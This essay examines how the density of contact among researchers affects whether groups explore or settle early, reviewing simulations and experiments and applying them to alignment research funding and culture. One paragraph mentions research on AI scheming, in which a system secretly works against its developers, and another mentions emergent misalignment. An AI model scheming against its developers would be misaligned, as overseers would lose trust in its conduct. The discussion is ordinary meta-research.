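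| Four groups | Pooled: all drop the better method | Apart: all drop it | Apart: at least one drops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trials each, new method succeeds 55% of the time | 21% | 0.5% | 70% |
| 100 trials each, 55% | 2% | 0.03% | 44% |
| 10 trials each, 70% | 0.2% | Under 0.001% | 18% |

Forty groups with ten trials each would also have a 2% chance of going wrong together, because they would still pool 400 results. Less contact therefore helps mainly when there are few researchers, each gathers little data, and the alternatives are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to respond to a shortage of evidence by letting people see less of it. They prefer to have some researchers keep exploring the less promising option, or to demand more evidence before anyone gives up.

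In the example, the groups could pool everything but drop the new method only if the odds against it reach about seven to one, which takes 15 or fewer successes in 40 trials. This stricter standard cuts the chance of losing the better method at that point from 21% to 2%. But if the new method were worse, they would still be using it after 40 trials 79% of the time, instead of 32%. A research field using this standard would spend more months on ideas that don't work.

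It is also hard to find a real case in which too much communication led a field to abandon a good idea. Zollman's example was stomach ulcers. Most doctors blamed them on acid until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes most of them. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer had examined 1,180 people and reported no bacteria in their stomachs, but his method was unsuited to finding this one. In the usual account, everyone read Palmer and gave up on the bacterial explanation for thirty years.

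In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021), Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann searched the English-language medical literature of the decade before Palmer's study and found that doctors had already largely abandoned the bacterial explanation. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong microbes and others could not repeat their results, while surgery that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. Palmer's study may have discouraged the few who remained, but it can't have been the main reason doctors gave up the explanation. Radomski and colleagues suspect that other examples will also be hard to find.

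One reason may be that such cases are rare. Another is survivorship bias, which also affects stories of chance discovery. If a whole field drops a good idea and nobody returns to it, historians have nothing to write about.

Some parts of alignment research probably meet the conditions. About 600 full-time researchers are spread over dozens of questions, which leaves only a handful on each, and a negative result can rest on very little data. For example, someone who reads only ten of a model's answers can easily miss emergent misalignment. If that person posts that the effect doesn't occur, others may not look for it. Posting that ten answers looked normal would do less harm, because ten normal answers rule out only rates above roughly 26% at 95% confidence. Most such experiments are also easy to repeat, so collecting more data is a better remedy than reducing contact.

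### Groups that settled too early

The researchers in Zollman's model choose between two methods, but most research problems have many possible solutions. Social scientists often picture these as a landscape in which each point is a solution and its height shows how well it works. Someone who only walks uphill will reach the top of a simple landscape with one hill, but may end up on a low hill in a rugged landscape, which has many.

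David Lazer and Allan Friedman modelled this kind of search in 2007. Their simulated searchers copied a neighbour who had a better solution, if there was one, and otherwise made small improvements of their own. Well-connected groups improved quickly but soon settled on the same mediocre solution. Groups with only local links did better in the long run.

Five years later, however, Mason and Watts's *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012) reported an experiment with people in which better-connected groups did better. In 256 online sessions, groups of 16 worked on a complex problem that involved finding the most rewarding spot on a map.

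Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, got yet another result with a task in which discoveries built on one another. Players worked in groups of six, and each had 72 attempts to make a remedy for a virus by mixing three ingredients. Certain mixtures unlocked a new ingredient on one of two paths, A or B, and that ingredient could unlock the next one on the same path. After the third step, further progress required ingredients from both paths.

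In the fully connected groups, each player saw all five others' remedies after every attempt. The partly connected groups were split into three pairs, and players occasionally switched pairs from the halfway point on. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students took part, which makes 24 groups of six. The published percentages are consistent with twelve groups of each kind.

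| By the end of the experiment | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the third step on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Reached the third step on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Reached both | 0% | 58.3% |

The difference in the last row, none of twelve against seven of twelve, is very unlikely to be due to chance. Players usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery, so everyone in a fully connected group ended up on the same path. On average, the group had found its best remedy by attempt 35. Going back to the other path would have meant accepting lower scores for a while, which nobody had a reason to do.

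Separation didn't always produce variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed to reach both third steps, all three pairs had happened to take the same path. The experiment does show that people who can see each other's successes tend to stop exploring, even when the alternative would eventually prove worthwhile. It can't show how often real problems require combining different paths, because Derex and Boyd designed the task so that the best remedies needed both.

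### Why the experiments disagree

Derex and Boyd attribute the conflict between their results and Mason and Watts's to the kind of search involved. On a map, a player stuck on a low hill can jump to any other spot at any time, so settling early does little harm. In the remedy task, a player who wants the third ingredient on the other path must first make the two before it.

An experiment with more realistic work supports this explanation. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, recruited 180 people with training in statistics and asked them to choose which of 14 variables to include in a predictive model, giving 16,384 (2¹⁴) possible models. In each of 15 rounds, participants could add or remove one variable, or copy someone else's whole model. Each of the eight trials had one fully connected group and one in which each person could see only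 four neighbours.

The sparse group found a better model than the fully connected group in all eight trials, and in four it found the best possible model, which no fully connected group did. Both kinds of group spent the same share of their turns exploring, but members of the sparse groups worked on more varied models, so they explored a wider range of possibilities.

Brackbill and Centola built the experiment around the conditions of Lazer and Friedman's model, which probably helps explain why the result was so one-sided. If a change made a participant's model worse, the software undid it, so nobody could accept a worse model on the way to a better one. Participants could copy each other but not talk.

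| Study | How people searched | Could they combine solutions? | Which groups did better in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazer and Friedman (simulation) | Small changes to their current solution | No | Less connected |
| Mason and Watts | Any spot on the map at any time | No | More connected |
| Derex and Boyd | Each discovery opened the next | Yes, and the best remedies required it | Partly separated |
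| Brackbill and Centola | One variable at a time | No | Less connected |

How long the search runs also matters. After the first round in Brackbill and Centola's trials, the average model in the fully connected groups was 69% better than in the sparse ones. Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups were also ahead at first. If either experiment had stopped early, its results would have favoured full connection. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a couple of years has a reason to prefer full connection because it produces decent answers quickly, but may also doubt that a decent answer will be good enough.

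In the simulations in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, denser links always made innovations more highly developed but reduced the number of different ones, and the average member did best with a moderate number of links. The best amount of contact therefore depends on whether a field needs one highly developed idea or many ideas to choose from. A field that doesn't yet know what will work has more use for many ideas.

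### Copying people and asking them

Nearly all these studies treat contact as a chance to copy. But when Peter Agre talked to the haematologist about his unwanted protein, he got a suggestion about his own research rather than copying the haematologist's.

Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson simulated this difference in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025). Sixteen searchers on a rugged landscape each had one of 100 skills, which let them see some moves that others couldn't. A searcher who copied moved to the best-placed neighbour's position, while one who collaborated stayed put and learned which moves the neighbours could see from the searcher's own position.

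Searchers connected in a line, each with at most two neighbours, did better than fully connected searchers when both groups only copied, but worse when both only collaborated. On a rugged landscape, fully connected searchers who only copied found worse solutions than searchers who never communicated, because copying moved them all to the same place.

When searchers collaborated, the best one did very well, but the others didn't learn from it, so the average was low. A little copying fixed this in the long run, and Akçakır and colleagues recommend collaborating first and copying later.

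The simulation makes advice look better than it is, since the neighbours' suggestions take no time and are always accurate. A real colleague may take an hour to understand the problem and then be wrong. Still, contact helps someone who has an odd result and needs to know what it might be, but does harm when it persuades people to abandon their work for whatever currently looks best. This distinction resolves much of the conflict between these models and the older anecdotes about chance encounters.

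The effect of network density also depends on how people copy each other. Barkoczi and Galesic's *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016) compared copying rules in a simulation. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, dense networks did better when people adopted the most common solution among their contacts, and sparse ones did better when people copied their most successful contact. Adopting the most common solution presumably slows convergence on an early leading idea, because an idea held by one person needs time to become common.

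Alignment researchers use their contacts both to collaborate and to copy. Discussing a strange training run over lunch is mostly collaboration. A newcomer who picks a topic because a leading lab has just published on it is copying, and a fellow who chooses from a list of mentors' projects is also copying to some extent.

### Do alignment researchers think too much alike?

Critics say people in the field share funders, training and friends. According to Transformer, much of the money for alignment work outside companies comes from donors with ties to effective altruism. The largest donor it discusses, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. A small group of similar donors also funds training programmes such as MATS. Researchers in Berkeley and San Francisco often have close friends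 or partners at the organisations they are supposed to scrutinise.

People who share funders and friends don't necessarily share ideas. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, so it funds at least some of its critics. Evidence that researchers try too few approaches would have to come from what they work on.

The most concrete example is mechanistic interpretability, which includes Nanda and colleagues' work on grokking. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributes the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle text, complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the established conferences and so rediscover existing methods.

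Hendrycks may be right about why so many people chose interpretability, but it's hard to tell from outside, because researchers would also crowd into it if it had the best results so far. In Zollman's model, everyone who joins the leading method is acting sensibly, but the group still does worse if nobody stays with the alternatives. So it's more useful to ask whether other approaches still have enough people to give them a fair test.

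The complaint about rediscovery concerns too little contact with other fields, which is a different problem from too much contact within one. The two problems often occur together. When the AI professor David Krueger asked alignment researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

A shared assumption can also affect how people read their results. Some critics compare research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which researchers read too much into the animals' signs. They point out that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect very powerful AI soon wrote most of the papers claiming to find scheming. That doesn't make the papers wrong, and people who don't expect scheming would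 be less likely to look for it. But a close group can easily miss its own habits of interpretation, and reviewers who don't share its expectations would help more than extra discussion within it.

### Researchers who pull in different directions

Nate Soares, whose institute MIRI stopped publishing most of its research, has the opposite worry. He thinks alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large doesn't finish in a quarter of the time. In his view, each new researcher talented enough to lead starts a new approach instead of speeding up an existing one. He names five such people, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and sees almost no overlap between their programmes. He has tried and failed to get several leading researchers to work in one direction.

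Soares doesn't think anyone is making a mistake. The range of possible approaches is huge, good intuitions are rare, and each new person's intuition tends to favor a different approach. He worries about time, because if every approach would succeed after 30 years of work, starting more of them wouldn't produce a solution any sooner.

Soares admits that real approaches would take different lengths of time, and this changes the picture considerably. Suppose each would take somewhere between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely. The fastest of *n* independent approaches then takes, on average,

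10 + 40/(*n* + 1) years.

| Approaches that start together | Average wait for the fastest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years |
| 5 | About 17 years |
| 20 | About 12 years |

The first few extra approaches save a lot of time, but later ones save little, because none can take less than ten years. Soares's point about stacking holds at the end of the table with the most approaches, where only faster work on a single approach could help. The numbers are invented, and in this example every approach eventually works. If most would fail, the case for starting many is stronger.

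Soares and the critics of insularity may both be right, since people can share funders, friends and beliefs about the future while working on unrelated theories. Soares is also describing a few founders of research programmes, while the critics are mainly describing the much larger number of people who joined later and often learned the field through the same fellowships.

### Paying for neglected approaches

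Some organisations deliberately look for ideas that others have passed over. AE Studio, a software consultancy with about 150 staff when it announced its plans, uses its profits to fund this kind of search. It began with devices that connect brains to computers and then moved into alignment. In terms of the landscape picture, its reasoning is that if the popular approaches have led researchers up a low hill, someone should be searching elsewhere.

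AE Studio listed ten neglected ideas. One is to study how the brain produces empathy and concern for others, and to build something similar into AI systems. It suspects alignment researchers overlook such work because most of them trained in mathematics and computer science. It also planned to offer prizes for outsiders' suggestions and to analyze a large collection of alignment writing for gaps.

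The company supports its strategy with a calculation. If 100 neglected approaches each have an independent 1% chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one is crucial is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,000 approaches, it is over 99%.

The result depends heavily on the 1%, which is only an illustration. If each idea had a 0.1% chance, 100 ideas would give less than 10%. The result also depends on the ideas being independent. Suppose all 100 rest on one assumption that is as likely to be false as true, and each has a 2% chance if it is true and none if it is false. Each idea's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance that at least one is crucial falls to about 43%. A hundred ideas from people with the same background are therefore less likely to include a crucial one than a hundred independent ideas would be.

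The calculation also leaves out the resources needed to try each approach. If the field's roughly 600 researchers were spread evenly over 100 approaches, each approach would have six people, who may be too few to recognise when they have a good idea. Funders could start with small grants and extend the ones that produce something unexpected. But they would have to be patient, because ending a grant after one disappointing result would recreate Zollman's problem.

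The PIBBSS fellowship addresses the problem of similar backgrounds more directly by recruiting from fields such as ecology and linguistics. Its fellows are more likely to bring different assumptions, as long as they don't adopt those of existing alignment researchers in their first months.

### Separate first, then compare

Organisers can combine isolation with contact. Derex and Boyd's pairs did well because they worked apart and then met. MIRI's closed programme had the isolation but not the later contact. Organisers of a workshop or shared office could ask several small teams to each write down an explanation of a puzzle before hearing anyone else's. This costs almost no money and delays the discussion by a few days.

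Teams could also wait to share opinions about which approach is winning until each approach has had a fair trial. Data, code and odd observations are less likely to make people switch approaches and mostly help them with their own work, so there is little reason to withhold them to keep the search broad.

A fellowship programme could test whether any of this works for alignment research. Its staff could train models to behave strangely for reasons that only they know, then ask fellows to find the cause. A cohort of 120 would make six pairs of ten-person groups. One group in each pair would share everything from the first day, and the other would work in small teams for two weeks before comparing notes. Two cohorts would give twelve pairs. If the arrangement made no difference, there would be only about a 4% chance of one arrangement or the other winning in at least ten of the twelve pairs.

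This test would directly measure whether people recognised something unexpected. Groups of AI agents could repeat it hundreds of times at little cost. But copies of the same model would start with much the same ideas, so separating them might achieve less than separating people.
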